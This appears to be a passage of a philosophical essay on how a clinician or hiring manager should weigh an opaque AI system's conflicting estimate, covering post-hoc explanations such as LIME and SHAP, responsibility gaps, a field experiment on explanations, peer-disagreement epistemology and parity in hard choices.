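Babushkina doubts that the percentage is a good reason. The classifier measures how well a photograph fits a pattern found in earlier photographs, and that pattern may have nothing to do with being a dog. If the person ends up with a true belief, this is largely luck. The person should therefore hold off and seek confirmation elsewhere, or accept that she is taking a moral risk.

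A guarantee is too much to require, though, since even a doctor's reading of a scan doesn't come with one. Babushkina compares the output to a coin flip or a stranger's opinion, neither of which guarantees the truth. But a classifier with a good record on similar photographs is right much more often than a coin flip, which is right half the time whatever the animal is. The snow example supports the weaker claim that a success rate is a good reason to believe an output only if one has grounds to think the present case resembles the cases used to measure the rate.

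The person in this example also has the safe option of leaving the animal at the shelter until she knows more. The scan case has no neutral choice, because withholding treatment is one of the two disputed options.

The biggest difference is that the output is her only evidence, whereas the clinician has also read the scan. If the clinician rejects the algorithm's 80%, she still has her own estimate of 30%. If there is a duty to examine reasons before acting on them, it applies to her reading as well as to the output, though having her own estimate makes it tempting to examine only the output. Like the algorithm, she learned to read scans from past examples, and she may be relying on something irrelevant, such as a resemblance to a harmless shadow she saw last week.

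With two estimates, she also doesn't have to accept or reject the output completely. Suppose she would pool the two figures at 57% if the output were sound, but would go back to 30% if it came from an irrelevant mark on the image. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that it came from such a mark, her probability of disease is 0.75 × 57% + 0.25 × 30%, or just over 50%. That is barely above the 50% action threshold in the scan case, so she should treat, but with a slightly stronger suspicion she should withhold treatment. She needs grounds for the suspicion beyond disliking the 80%, such as a report that the system has relied on irrelevant marks before.

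### Responsibility and access to reasons

Babushkina thinks people remain responsible for what they do with an output they haven't examined, because they are free and can look for relevant information. They may even be to blame for letting a program weaken their understanding of the situation. Baum and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from Herbert's similar ignorance that he is not directly responsible for his decision about April.

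They don't want to excuse Herbert, because they want hiring decisions to have someone who can fittingly be blamed or praised for them. This is partly because the prospect of blame encourages care, and partly a matter of justice. A fully automated system could leave a *responsibility gap*, where it excludes April and nobody is responsible. Blaming the developers won't always close the gap, since the bias may have been impossible to foresee.

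Baum and colleagues therefore think that a person often has to make the final decision. But to be responsible for it, Herbert must do more than sign it. He must also know enough about what he is doing, which is called the *epistemic condition* of responsibility. They argue that he needs an explanation of the recommendation, and that the most suitable kind gives reasons.

If the system gave its reasons, Herbert could respond to it much as he would to a colleague. Suppose it explains that people with April's qualifications usually leave within a year. He might decide that a year of her work is worth more than five years of anyone else's, so her ability outweighs the risk. He might know that she has just bought a house nearby, which makes the pattern a poor guide to whether she will leave. Or he might know that the people who left all worked for a manager the company has since dismissed, which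 undercuts the system's reason.

In a footnote, Baum and colleagues describe a case that shows why reasons can be more useful than verdicts. A system makes the best recommendation it can with its information, but the person has further information that, combined with the system's, shows the recommendation is terrible. She can't see this because she doesn't know what the system relied on. For example, a program might recommend a drug because of a blood test that the clinician hasn't seen, while she knows that the patient takes another medicine. Neither fact alone rules out the drug, but together they make it dangerous. Pooling the program's confidence with hers wouldn't reveal the danger.

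Their claim about responsibility is less convincing. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 5% death rate doesn't know whether this patient will die, but she is responsible for deciding to take the risk. Herbert likewise knows that he may be wronging April or harming his company, and we could blame him for not considering how likely each is. Baum and colleagues' view that people are responsible for actions *under a description* can soften the disagreement. Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April, or for taking a chance with her application, without being responsible for discriminating against her.

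Even a truthful explanation may not tell Herbert whether a recommendation is biased. Baum and colleagues mention that bias can enter a system through an applicant's university, hobbies or postcode. If the explanation is "her university", he still has to find out whether the university predicts applicants' job performance or only their race.

### Explanations that do not report the cause

Explanations of opaque systems are often *post-hoc*, meaning that a second program generates them after the first has produced its output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that two widely used post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, produce rationalisations.

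LIME builds a simple formula that matches the opaque system's decision in one case. If a bank's system refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a formula that gives the same result, and the bank can then tell him how much more income he would have needed according to that formula. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different formula, because a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not everywhere.

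SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Babic and colleagues use the example of Alice and Bob, who share a ride that costs $20. Alice has the better customer rating, so if she books first the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first it costs $15, and adding Alice costs $5. The method averages what each person adds, giving $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. The split may be fair, but Alice doesn't add $7.50 in either order. In the same way, a SHAP figure for a patient's age is one way of dividing up the prediction and doesn't describe a step the system went through.

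Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether a second program can explain an opaque algorithm. The second program might produce a heatmap or a decision tree, but the user needs a reason to believe that this output is accurate. The second program may also be opaque, and it may ignore variables that mattered. Explaining it would take a third program, and so on.

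This regress shows that a heatmap doesn't prove its own accuracy, but people can test a heatmap without understanding the program that drew it. If it highlights the shadow, they can remove the shadow from the image and see whether the system's output changes. Durán and Jongsma also think that reliability can justify trust in an opaque algorithm. If so, it should be able to justify trust in an opaque explainer too.

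Babic and colleagues would rather ask for justifications than for explanations of this kind. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, while a *normative reason* is one that supports the act. An American appeals judge usually checks whether there were errors and whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to uncover that judge's true motives. Babic and colleagues think we can similarly trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They are mainly concerned with ethical justification, such as justifying how a system distributes donated organs, but the distinction also helps with the scan.

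Suppose an explainer highlights a jagged edge on the shadow that the clinician hadn't noticed. If jagged edges are a sign of disease, she has a new reason to raise her estimate, whether or not the system used the edge to reach its 80%. If she checks and finds that the edge is smooth, she has refuted the explanation, but she has no new reason to doubt the 80%, because the system may have based it on something else. So an explanation can help her correct her own reading even if it is a rationalisation, but it must be faithful before she can use it to discredit the system's reading.

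An explainer built to support an algorithm's outputs will nearly always find something that seems to support them. If it finds a suspicious feature in 90% of sick patients and 60% of healthy ones, finding one multiplies the odds of disease by only 1.5.

### Trusting a system without seeing its reasons

Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in believing a system's results without knowing how it works, if they have evidence that the process usually gives trustworthy results. On this view, called *computational reliabilism*, a doctor would be justified in trusting a recommended dose of chemotherapy because it came from a reliable program.

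Medicine already relies on some treatments that researchers don't fully understand. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades without a full explanation of how it relieves pain. They also point out that understanding can reduce trust. If a perfectly transparent program for allocating organs penalised patients who drove red sports cars, people would trust it less once they learned how it worked.

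Computational reliabilism requires more than a high test score. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a program that derives a "criminality score" from photographs of faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. The same standard would exclude the classifier that relied on snow, but only once somebody had discovered that it did so.

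Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an action, because a doctor also has to deliberate about what would be desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action. In the scan case, the action threshold already closes most of that gap.

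If computational reliabilism is right, people can sometimes rely on an output responsibly without knowing the reasons behind it, so explanations aren't strictly necessary. But the theory doesn't settle what the clinician should do when two reliable sources conflict. If her own readings are usually right, the theory justifies her in trusting those too. She needs to know which source is more reliable when they disagree, and reasons are most useful to her when no record can show this.

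### An explanation that made decisions worse

Explanations can make decisions worse, even though people are free to ignore them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which this happened, run from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must assess each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, meaning a year or more out of work against their will.

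A model gave each person a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. The counsellor could keep the rating or replace it, and then recorded her confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues randomly assigned six job centres to two groups. The 77 counsellors at three centres saw only the score and rating, while the 79 at the other three also saw a SHAP explanation listing six features that had influenced the rating. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

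Wan and colleagues looked at the control group to find out where the counsellors and the model disagreed. Other things being equal, the model tended to predict long-term unemployment for people with a college education. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, since they tended to lower the ratings of college graduates. The researchers then compared high-risk predictions whose explanation listed college education with those whose explanation didn't. For the control group, they used what the explanation would have listed. There were 5,728 predictions in all.

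Final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate at the centres with explanations when college education wasn't on the list. When it was, the gap was 10.4 points larger (standard error 3.0), or about 14 points in total.

Wan and colleagues also separated the predictions that counsellors kept from those they overruled. Adding up their coefficients gives the following differences between the centres with explanations and those without:

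| Explanation listed college education | Counsellor's decision | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Difference in confidence (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept the prediction | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| No | Overruled it | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Yes | Kept the prediction | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Yes | Overruled it | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the loss of accuracy was in the last row. When counsellors overruled a prediction with college education on the list, the coefficient for the extra loss was −0.166 (standard error 0.058). In the confidence figures, listing college education had a coefficient of +0.171 when counsellors kept the prediction, and overruling it changed that coefficient by −0.331.

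A counsellor's decision about a high-risk prediction is correct only if she keeps a correct prediction or overrules a wrong one. So if the explanations caused the differences in accuracy, they must have done so by changing *which* predictions the counsellors overruled. Wan and colleagues suggest that seeing college education on the list drew the counsellors' attention to a point of conflict and away from other relevant features. That is plausible, but they didn't measure attention.

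Counsellors who saw college education on the list and still overruled the model made worse choices, but they were slightly less sure of themselves. The explanations therefore don't seem to have made them more stubborn.

Although the experiment covered thousands of cases, it had only three centres in each group, so ordinary differences between offices or local job markets could account for part of the result. It also ran through the start of the pandemic, when old beliefs about who finds work may have been unusually unreliable. Wan and colleagues accept that in other circumstances a person's conflicting belief might contain useful information and improve decisions.

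The explanations also contained very little detail. A counsellor could see that college education had raised the risk, but not why. Perhaps graduates wait longer for a suitable job, or the graduates who registered at these centres were unusual. Without knowing the reason, she couldn't tell whether the pattern applied to the person in front of her. Wan and colleagues propose that people should learn how developers trained a model and why it might have found a particular pattern, and that systems should take account of what people already believe. They also want people and systems to be able to negotiate using arguments and evidence, with feedback showing where each has been wrong. The counsellors had received no feedback on their accuracy.

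### Whether better outcomes require explanations

Those who think reliability is enough usually argue that if an opaque system makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a less accurate system that people can understand will harm patients. Buijsman, writing in *Minds and Machines*, replies that explanations often lead to better outcomes. Patients are affected by the final decision rather than by the system's accuracy itself, and a person usually makes that decision after seeing the system's recommendation.

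Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the output of a program that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their minds. People who saw the program's output were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a control group without it. When people disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

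People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with a program's help. Recruiters whose program was 85% accurate did worse than those whose program was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

Neither study shows that an explanation would fix the problem. Both could equally support letting the program decide alone. Buijsman therefore also needs evidence that explanations help, and he admits that this evidence is limited. In several experiments, showing people which features had influenced an output, or what would have changed it, improved their performance little or not at all.

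Buijsman replies that those methods don't really explain the system. Someone who understands a system should be better at predicting its output in new cases, and the participants in these experiments were not. Without this independent test, one could protect the theory from any bad result by saying that an explanation that didn't help wasn't a real one.

The evidence that explanations help comes from a few studies in which researchers designed them for a particular task so that people could easily check the answer. Overreliance fell and overall performance improved. In Spatola's study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they relied on it just as much after it started making more mistakes.

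Buijsman also considers the benefits of explanations beyond a single decision. A person who receives a mistaken decision may accept all the facts behind it but dispute the reasoning, which she can do only if someone can tell her what the reasoning was. Developers can also correct a system more easily if they know why it failed. Such corrections could improve outcomes over time even if the explanations didn't improve the decisions they accompanied.

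He concludes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. But he expects this to be rare where people must either accept an output or openly disagree with it, and he recommends giving AI other roles. For instance, a program might measure the shadow and compare it with last year's scan, but leave the clinician to estimate the probability of disease. She could then explain her decision without explaining the program. This would prevent some conflicts, but it would not help a clinician whose program has already given her an estimate of 80%.

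### An explanation the scan reader could use

For the clinician to adjudicate, an explanation has to show what the 80% depended on, and she must be able to check it without first trusting either estimate. One method is to hide part of the image and run the system again. Suppose the figure drops from 80% to 35% when a certain region is hidden, and hardly moves when anything else is. (The blank patch might itself confuse the system, so whoever runs the test should also try filling the region with ordinary-looking tissue.)

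If the region contains only a label that one hospital ward puts on its scans, the clinician has undercut the output. The model may have linked the label to illness because that ward had many sick patients in the training data. The 80% then gives her no reason to abandon her 30%, just as the snow gives no information about the animal.

The region might instead contain a faint line that she had overlooked. She would then have a new first-order reason and should reconsider her estimate. Her new estimate might be 50% or 90%, depending on what such lines usually mean, and she would base it on the line, not on the system's figure.

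The hardest case is when the region contains the shadow. She would learn that she and the system are relying on the same evidence, so she shouldn't multiply their odds as if their evidence were separate. But she still wouldn't know whether the shadow is an artefact. To judge that, she would need something like a set of earlier scans with similar shadows and confirmed diagnoses. If 18 of 24 such patients had the disease, she would have a good reason to favour the system's reading, provided she could see the resemblance herself and nobody had chosen the scans with the diagnoses in mind.

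A hospital may have no such collection. The clinician would then know that her reading and the system's differ over what one shadow means, but she would still have no reason to prefer either.

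## What the peer disagreement debate says to do

If the clinician has no grounds for rating herself above or below the system, its estimate of 80% is itself some evidence against her 30%. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s about how strong such evidence is. *Conciliationism* is the view that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move her confidence towards the peer's. On the *steadfast view*, she may sometimes leave it unchanged. Nearly all of this debate is about disagreements between people, so applying it to a program takes some work.

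### The restaurant case

Five friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the bill evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45.

The example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). The two friends have done this many times and usually agree. When they disagree, each is right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as confident as they normally do. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

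He compares the friends to two people whose watches are the same make and have worked equally well so far. One shows 4:10 and the other 4:20. Each owner now has as much reason to distrust her own watch as the other's, because wearing a watch doesn't make it more accurate.

Unlike a sum, which has a definite answer, a scan may support only a probability. Christensen therefore adds a case in which two weather forecasters have the same data and training, and equally good records. Applying their models takes some judgement, and one puts the chance of rain at 55%, the other at 45%. He thinks they too should move their estimates towards each other.

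### The argument step by step

Applied to the scan, the argument for conciliationism goes roughly like this:

1. Before looking at the scan, the clinician thought that she and the system would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed.
2. Apart from the disagreement itself, she has learned nothing that makes an error by one of them more likely than an error by the other.
3. In judging who made the error, she may not rely on her own reading of the scan.
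4. So she should think each of them equally likely to have misread it.
5. So her estimate should give the two readings equal weight.

Step 1 says that the system is her peer in Elga's sense, but step 2 can fail even between peers. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the one who was wrong if you disagreed on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong when you do disagree on one. A clinician who has been awake for twenty hours should favour the system for the same reason.

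Much of the dispute is about step 3, the *independence principle*. In Christensen's version, you should assess explanations of a disagreement without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed matter. You can still discount a friend's claim that her child is the best violinist in the school, because you knew before hearing the child play that parents tend to overrate their children. But the clinician can't dismiss the 80% by calling the shadow an artefact, because that is the reading in dispute.

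Someone who feels certain should still take a peer's disagreement into account. Christensen imagines two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate, though not infallible. If one judges that a number is prime and the other judges that it isn't, the first should become less confident, even though the number still looks prime to her. Experienced clinicians often read scans at a glance in a similar way.

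Elga supports step 4 by asking what would happen if the clinician favoured herself. Suppose she were entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever she and the system disagree. After 50 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in 35. If she treated the cases as independent, she would be more than 99% sure that she had been right in most of them. Elga considers it absurd that she could get such excellent evidence of being the better reader without anyone checking a diagnosis. He adds that a similar argument rules out giving oneself *less* weight than a peer, so the clinician can't favour the system just because it is a computer either.

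Step 5 connects her opinion of her own reading to her opinion about the patient. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) treats this connection as a separate claim, because it concerns all higher-order evidence and not only disagreement. In one example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that the altitude may be depriving her brain of oxygen. Pilots in that condition feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. It seems obvious that the pilot should become less sure about the fuel. Justin admits that philosophers haven't settled whether higher-order evidence should always have this effect, but he thinks conciliationism probably follows if it does.

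If one of the two readings of the scan is correct, giving them equal weight again yields an average of 55%, so the clinician should treat. To withhold treatment, she would need a reason to think the system's reading is less than 40% likely to be correct.

Levinstein argues in *With All Due Respect* that people should give their peers equal weight on average over many disagreements, but that someone who considers both parties reliable should usually give more weight to the stronger opinion in a particular case. If a stronger opinion is one further from 50%, the system's is stronger here, so the clinician's revised figure would be above 55% and she should still treat. She should correct the system's 80% for any overconfidence before deciding whose opinion is stronger.

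### Whether the independence principle forbids too much

Suppose the friend in the restaurant says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. It would be sensible to dismiss this answer, and the obvious reason is that nobody's share can exceed the total. But that is also the reason for thinking $450 is wrong, so the independence principle seems to rule out dismissing the answer on that basis.

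Christensen replies that you can rely on a fact about your reasoning without relying on the reasoning itself. The fact here is that you compared the answer with the total, a kind of check that hardly ever goes wrong, and you have no reason to think your friend did the same. Elga replies that before dinner you would have expected to be right in any disagreement where your friend's answer struck you as insane. Neither reply helps the clinician much, because 80% is not an insane estimate for a scan she rates at 30%.

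Justin discusses a harder example, in which Rory's colleague Max, who is normally as well informed about history as she is, denies that the Black Death happened. Justin thinks Rory has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If she and Max are peers in common historical knowledge, she can't appeal to what everybody learns at school, but she can appeal to an article about the plague that she has just read. He concedes that his account is incomplete, since it is unclear what Rory should do if Max has read the same article.

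On this narrower version, the clinician could appeal to the patient's old operation if the system had received only the image. In the basic scan case she has only the image herself, so she still has no independent reason to dismiss the 80%. Rejecting conciliationism wouldn't remove every such problem. Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that many less conciliatory accounts face some of the same difficulties.

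### Whether the scan itself still counts

Kelly's main objection in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* is that conciliationists ignore the original evidence. He imagines two people with the same evidence for a hypothesis, one 80% confident in it and the other 20%. The evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and only the second person has judged it correctly. If both move to 50%, their conclusion depends only on what they happened to think, not on what the evidence supports.

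The problem with splitting the difference is worse when both peers make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one peer estimates 70% and the other 90%. If they split the difference, both end up at 80%, which is supposedly reasonable even though neither had good reason to be so confident before they met.

A conciliationist can reply that the evidence does count, because it influenced both opinions. Good judges' opinions usually reflect what the evidence supports, and when they don't, the judges are in a poor position to notice. Kelly himself accepts that if enough reliable people independently made the same mistake, it would become reasonable for them to believe the mistaken conclusion, so the dispute is partly about how many people that takes.

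Kelly thinks a peer's disagreement counts as evidence. Even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another tells her that it fails. On his *total evidence view*, what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' reactions, and there is no fixed rule for how much each counts.

On this view, the clinician should end up between 30% and 55% if the scan really supports 30%, and between 55% and 80% if it supports 80%. This may correctly describe what is reasonable, but she can't follow it without knowing which reading is right. Kelly may be right that someone who recognises what the evidence supports has more justification for trusting her judgement than someone who is mistaken about it, but a clinician who has misread a shadow will usually believe she has read it correctly.

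The same difficulty affects Kelly's answer to Elga's argument about track records. Kelly's view allows a clinician who has read most of the disputed scans better than the system to become confident, over time, that she is the better reader, though it doesn't allow everyone to be 70% confident in every disagreement. Elga thinks this is absurd even if she is right, since she has only compared the system's answers with her own. A worse reader could make the same comparison and find it just as reassuring.

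Kelly and the conciliationists may not disagree much about the scan, though. Kelly agrees that two spectators who see different horses win a close race should both suspend judgement, because each has only her impression of the race to go on and neither had a better view. Recognising a shadow at a glance is quite similar. Kelly also thinks that if you don't know how a peer reached an opinion, it is reasonable to treat the two opinions even-handedly until you learn more, because the peer may have noticed something you missed. A clinician facing an opaque system is in much the same position. Unless she can find out what produced the 80%, even on Kelly's view, she has little reason to stay well below 55%.

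### What the clinician knows about herself

Some defenders of the steadfast view argue that people know more about their own state of mind than about a peer's. The friend who got $43 knows that she is sincere, sober and paying attention, but she has to take this on trust about the friend who got $45. The independence principle allows her to use this knowledge because it doesn't depend on her calculation.

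How much self-knowledge helps depends on how common jokes and hidden drunkenness are compared with ordinary slips. Suppose each friend makes an ordinary slip on 5% of bills, and the second friend also gives a wrong answer on 0.1% of bills because she is joking or secretly drunk. When the two disagree, the first friend has about a 50.5% chance of being right, instead of 50%. Self-knowledge makes a big difference only when an ordinary slip is very unlikely, as with the answer of $450.

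In the scan case, the clinician lacks even this small advantage. She can establish that she is sincere and alert, but this only rules out errors that the system wouldn't make anyway, because a program doesn't joke, drink or lose interest. The system could have a hidden fault, such as a corrupted file, but a gap of this size is only weak evidence of one.

A bolder response is to *demote* the peer, treating the disagreement as evidence that she is less reliable than one had thought. Justin discusses a version of this by the philosopher David Enoch. Suppose one copy-editor finds 76 mistakes in an article and an equally good colleague finds 70. Enoch argues that the first can't avoid starting from her own beliefs. From her point of view, she is comparing the fact that there are 76 mistakes with her colleague's belief that there are 70. She should trust both herself and her colleague less, but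 may reduce her trust in her colleague more.

Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once against the belief and once against the colleague. But one piece of evidence can legitimately affect several beliefs. Suppose the clinician thinks that she and the system are each equally likely to be a good reader, who errs on 5% of scans, or a mediocre one, who errs on 25%. If both give yes-or-no answers and their errors are independent, a single disagreement raises each one's chance of being mediocre from 50% to about 64%. She should therefore trust both less, by the same amount. To lower her trust in the system more than her trust in herself, she would have to assume that her own reading was probably right, which is the point in dispute.

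According to Comesaña's *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012), conciliationists think you should always respond to a disagreement in proportion to how much you trusted the peer beforehand, while their opponents claim only that there are possible exceptions. A single convincing exception would therefore refute conciliationism as a universal rule, but it wouldn't show that the clinician's disagreement with the system is another exception.

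### Whether both estimates could be reasonable

*Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can make more than one level of confidence reasonable. Kelly gives the example of two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less. Each considers the other's level of confidence reasonable, so neither seems to have a reason to change. He therefore thinks the equal weight view depends on the assumption that any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence reasonable, which he considers extreme.

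Christensen responds with a case about two doctors and a seriously ill patient. Two theories could explain the symptoms, one simpler and the other a slightly better fit to the data. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, while the second cares more about fit and gives the simpler theory 35%. If the simpler theory is true, the patient's best chance of survival is an excruciatingly painful treatment.

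Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order this treatment while admitting that the evidence supports 35% just as well as 65%. If the doctor believes that his colleague's way of weighing evidence is as accurate as his own, he has no reason to expect his own figure to be better this time. If he believes it is less accurate, it is odd for him to call it equally reasonable.

Justin accepts permissivism about rationality, the view that two people can both be rational and still reach different conclusions. He assumes only that the evidence makes at most one level of confidence the most accurate. He takes peers to be people in an equally good position to be accurate.

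Permissivism is most plausible for small differences, such as 30% versus 35%, which wouldn't affect the treatment. If 30% and 80% were both reasonable, the clinician would be permitted to keep her own estimate, but she could just as reasonably have arrived at the system's. That permission doesn't give her a reason to act on her estimate rather than the system's, so permissivism would leave her choice as arbitrary as the sceptical argument made it seem.

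### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Weatherson points out that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. Justin examines Dixon's recent version of the resulting objection. If peers who disagree should suspend judgement, then philosophers who are peers and disagree about conciliationism should suspend judgement about it. Anyone who defends conciliationism will need further premises, and some peer will almost certainly reject those too.

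Justin replies that the objection is weaker if belief comes in degrees. If a philosopher who is 90% confident in conciliationism averages figures with a colleague who is undecided at 50%, both end up at 70%, which still favours conciliationism. Justin admits that this helps only in a narrow set of cases. If the colleague had been at 10%, the average would have been 50%. He then looks for other exceptions using weighted averages.

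Bogardus (2009) answers the objection by distinguishing between knowledge gained from reports and knowledge gained by direct acquaintance. This distinction probably wouldn't help the clinician keep her 30%, because she is directly acquainted with the shadow but not with what it means.

Conciliationism could be bad advice about philosophy and still be good advice about scans. Researchers could test it on scans by checking whether clinicians who average their estimates with a peer's do better than those who don't. Without such evidence, the disagreement among philosophers does matter to the clinician. Suppose she has equal confidence in conciliationism, on which her estimate should be 55%, and in a steadfast view on which it should stay at 30%. If she averages the two recommendations, she gets 42.5% and withholds treatment. She would have to be more than 80% confident in conciliationism to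 treat. (It is also controversial whether people should average the recommendations of competing theories in this way.)

### Where a program differs from a human peer

Christensen can make his point with watches because a peer, as Elga defines it, only has to be as likely as you to be right. Kelly imagines building a rain-forecasting machine that is right 70% of the time, about as often as his human peers. He thinks it would be odd to treat a peer's forecast differently from the machine's, since both are equally good evidence of rain. He uses this against the equal weight view, and finds it "somewhat desperate" to call the machine a robot peer, though Elga's definition would allow it.

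The comparison is weaker when it comes to discussion. Christensen's two doctors talk until they discover that one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit. Each then knows that the other has heard the opposing reasons and still disagrees. The clinician can't know whether the system's estimate would still be 80% if it took into account her reasons for thinking the shadow is an artefact. As with the colleague on the long flight, this doesn't make the 80% less likely to be right, but she can only compare it with her own estimate, as peers do before they discuss their reasons.

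The clinician and the program also make different kinds of errors. Two human readers tend to find the same scans difficult, so if they are equally good overall, they are probably about equally good on any one scan. But a program might be misled by a label in the corner of the image, which a clinician would ignore, while she might be misled by having seen three harmless shadows that morning. So they can be peers overall without being equals on this scan. Elga's version of the equal weight view allows for this, since it takes the circumstances of the disagreement into account, but the clinician has to know which circumstances matter. She knows from experience how tiredness affects people, but she may learn what confuses the program only if someone has tested it.

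A clinician can also easily give too much weight to agreement between programs. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the people of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Someone who believes something only because her teacher did adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. If a second hospital runs the same program on the scan and also gets 80%, the clinician has learned almost nothing new. Two programs trained on the same images may not be much better than one.

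### From belief to treatment

Some conciliationists think that peers who reach opposite conclusions should suspend judgement. Kelly quotes Richard Feldman, who considers this the reasonable response when someone just as sensible and careful has reviewed the same information and disagrees. A historian can suspend judgement about who started a fire in 1666 and leave the question open, but if the clinician suspends judgement about the disease and does nothing, she has withheld treatment.

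The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you can restate a disagreement about an action as a disagreement about a claim, such as "we should treat this patient". But even if the people involved suspend judgement on the claim, they still have to choose what to do.

Suspended judgement also doesn't correspond to any definite probability. If it means only that the probability of disease is between 30% and 80%, the clinician still doesn't know what to do, because the action threshold of 50% falls within that range.

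Conciliationists who work with probabilities can give her a definite answer, since 55% is above 50%. But that figure assumes the two readings are equally likely to be correct, and she may be able to say only that the system's reading has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being correct. If she considers every value in that range equally likely, she can average them and get 55% again. If she has no idea which values are more likely, she can say only that the probability of disease is between 45% and 65%, a range that includes the 50% threshold.

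## Choosing when no method decides

The clinician can compare track records, look for private information, examine the reasons on both sides and treat the system as a peer, and still not know whether to treat the patient or withhold treatment. She has to do one or the other anyway. What she may reasonably do depends on why the methods failed, and she can be equally torn in quite different situations.

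The riskier treatment from the discussion of pooling rules, which has a benefit of 4, a harm of 6 and an action threshold of 60%, shows how much is at stake in each. If the probability of disease is p, treating is worth 10p − 6 and withholding treatment is worth zero.

### Four ways to be undecided

- *A tie*: her best estimate is exactly 60%, so treating and withholding have the same expected value.
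- *Parity or incomparability*: the options serve different values, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one. Neither is better overall, but they aren't equally good either.
- *An imprecise probability*: she can say only that the probability lies somewhere in a range that includes 60%.
- *A clash of methods*: two defensible pooling rules put the probability on opposite sides of 60%, and she has no agreed method for choosing between them.

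Ties are easy to recognise because a slight improvement to either option breaks them. Suppose the manufacturer makes the side effects slightly milder, so that a needless treatment does a harm of 5.9 instead of 6. At 60%, treating is now worth 0.04 rather than zero, and the clinician should treat. If she is still just as torn after the improvement, the options were not tied.

In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) uses this test to argue that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out the argument with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. But it seems wrong to say that he would be, so the two aren't equal.

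Herbert's hiring decision could have the same structure. Suppose he favours April, who is brilliant but may leave within a year, while the system favours Ben, who is good and would probably stay for ten. Herbert can't say which is better for the company. If he still can't say after learning that Ben has an extra useful certificate, their merits don't balance exactly.

A system that gives each applicant a single score can't represent this. One score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, and any small improvement breaks a tie. The system may have ranked Ben above April only because it had to put them in some order. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that giving each applicant an interval wouldn't solve the problem either, and includes a proof that interval values are incompatible with parity.

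### Parity, incomparability or vagueness

Joseph Raz, who defends pre-emption, treats options that fail the small-improvement test as incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Chang thinks they can still be comparable, and argues for this with a chain of small steps. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad composer, so those two are comparable. If Talentlessi improves a little at a time until he is as good as Mozart, no single small improvement seems able to make him incomparable with Michelangelo, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither is better and they aren't equal, they must stand in some further relation, which Chang calls parity.

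Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is as vague as "heap", the chain proves nothing. If the word is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or convinces nobody who doubted it. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, though she has argued separately that vagueness isn't the explanation.

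Chang (2012) argues in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* that a justified choice depends on some comparative relation between the options. If April and Ben were truly incomparable, Herbert therefore couldn't justify hiring either over the other, though he may be able to if they are on a par. If "better for the company" is only vague, he could make it more precise, for instance by asking how much the next vacancy would cost to fill.

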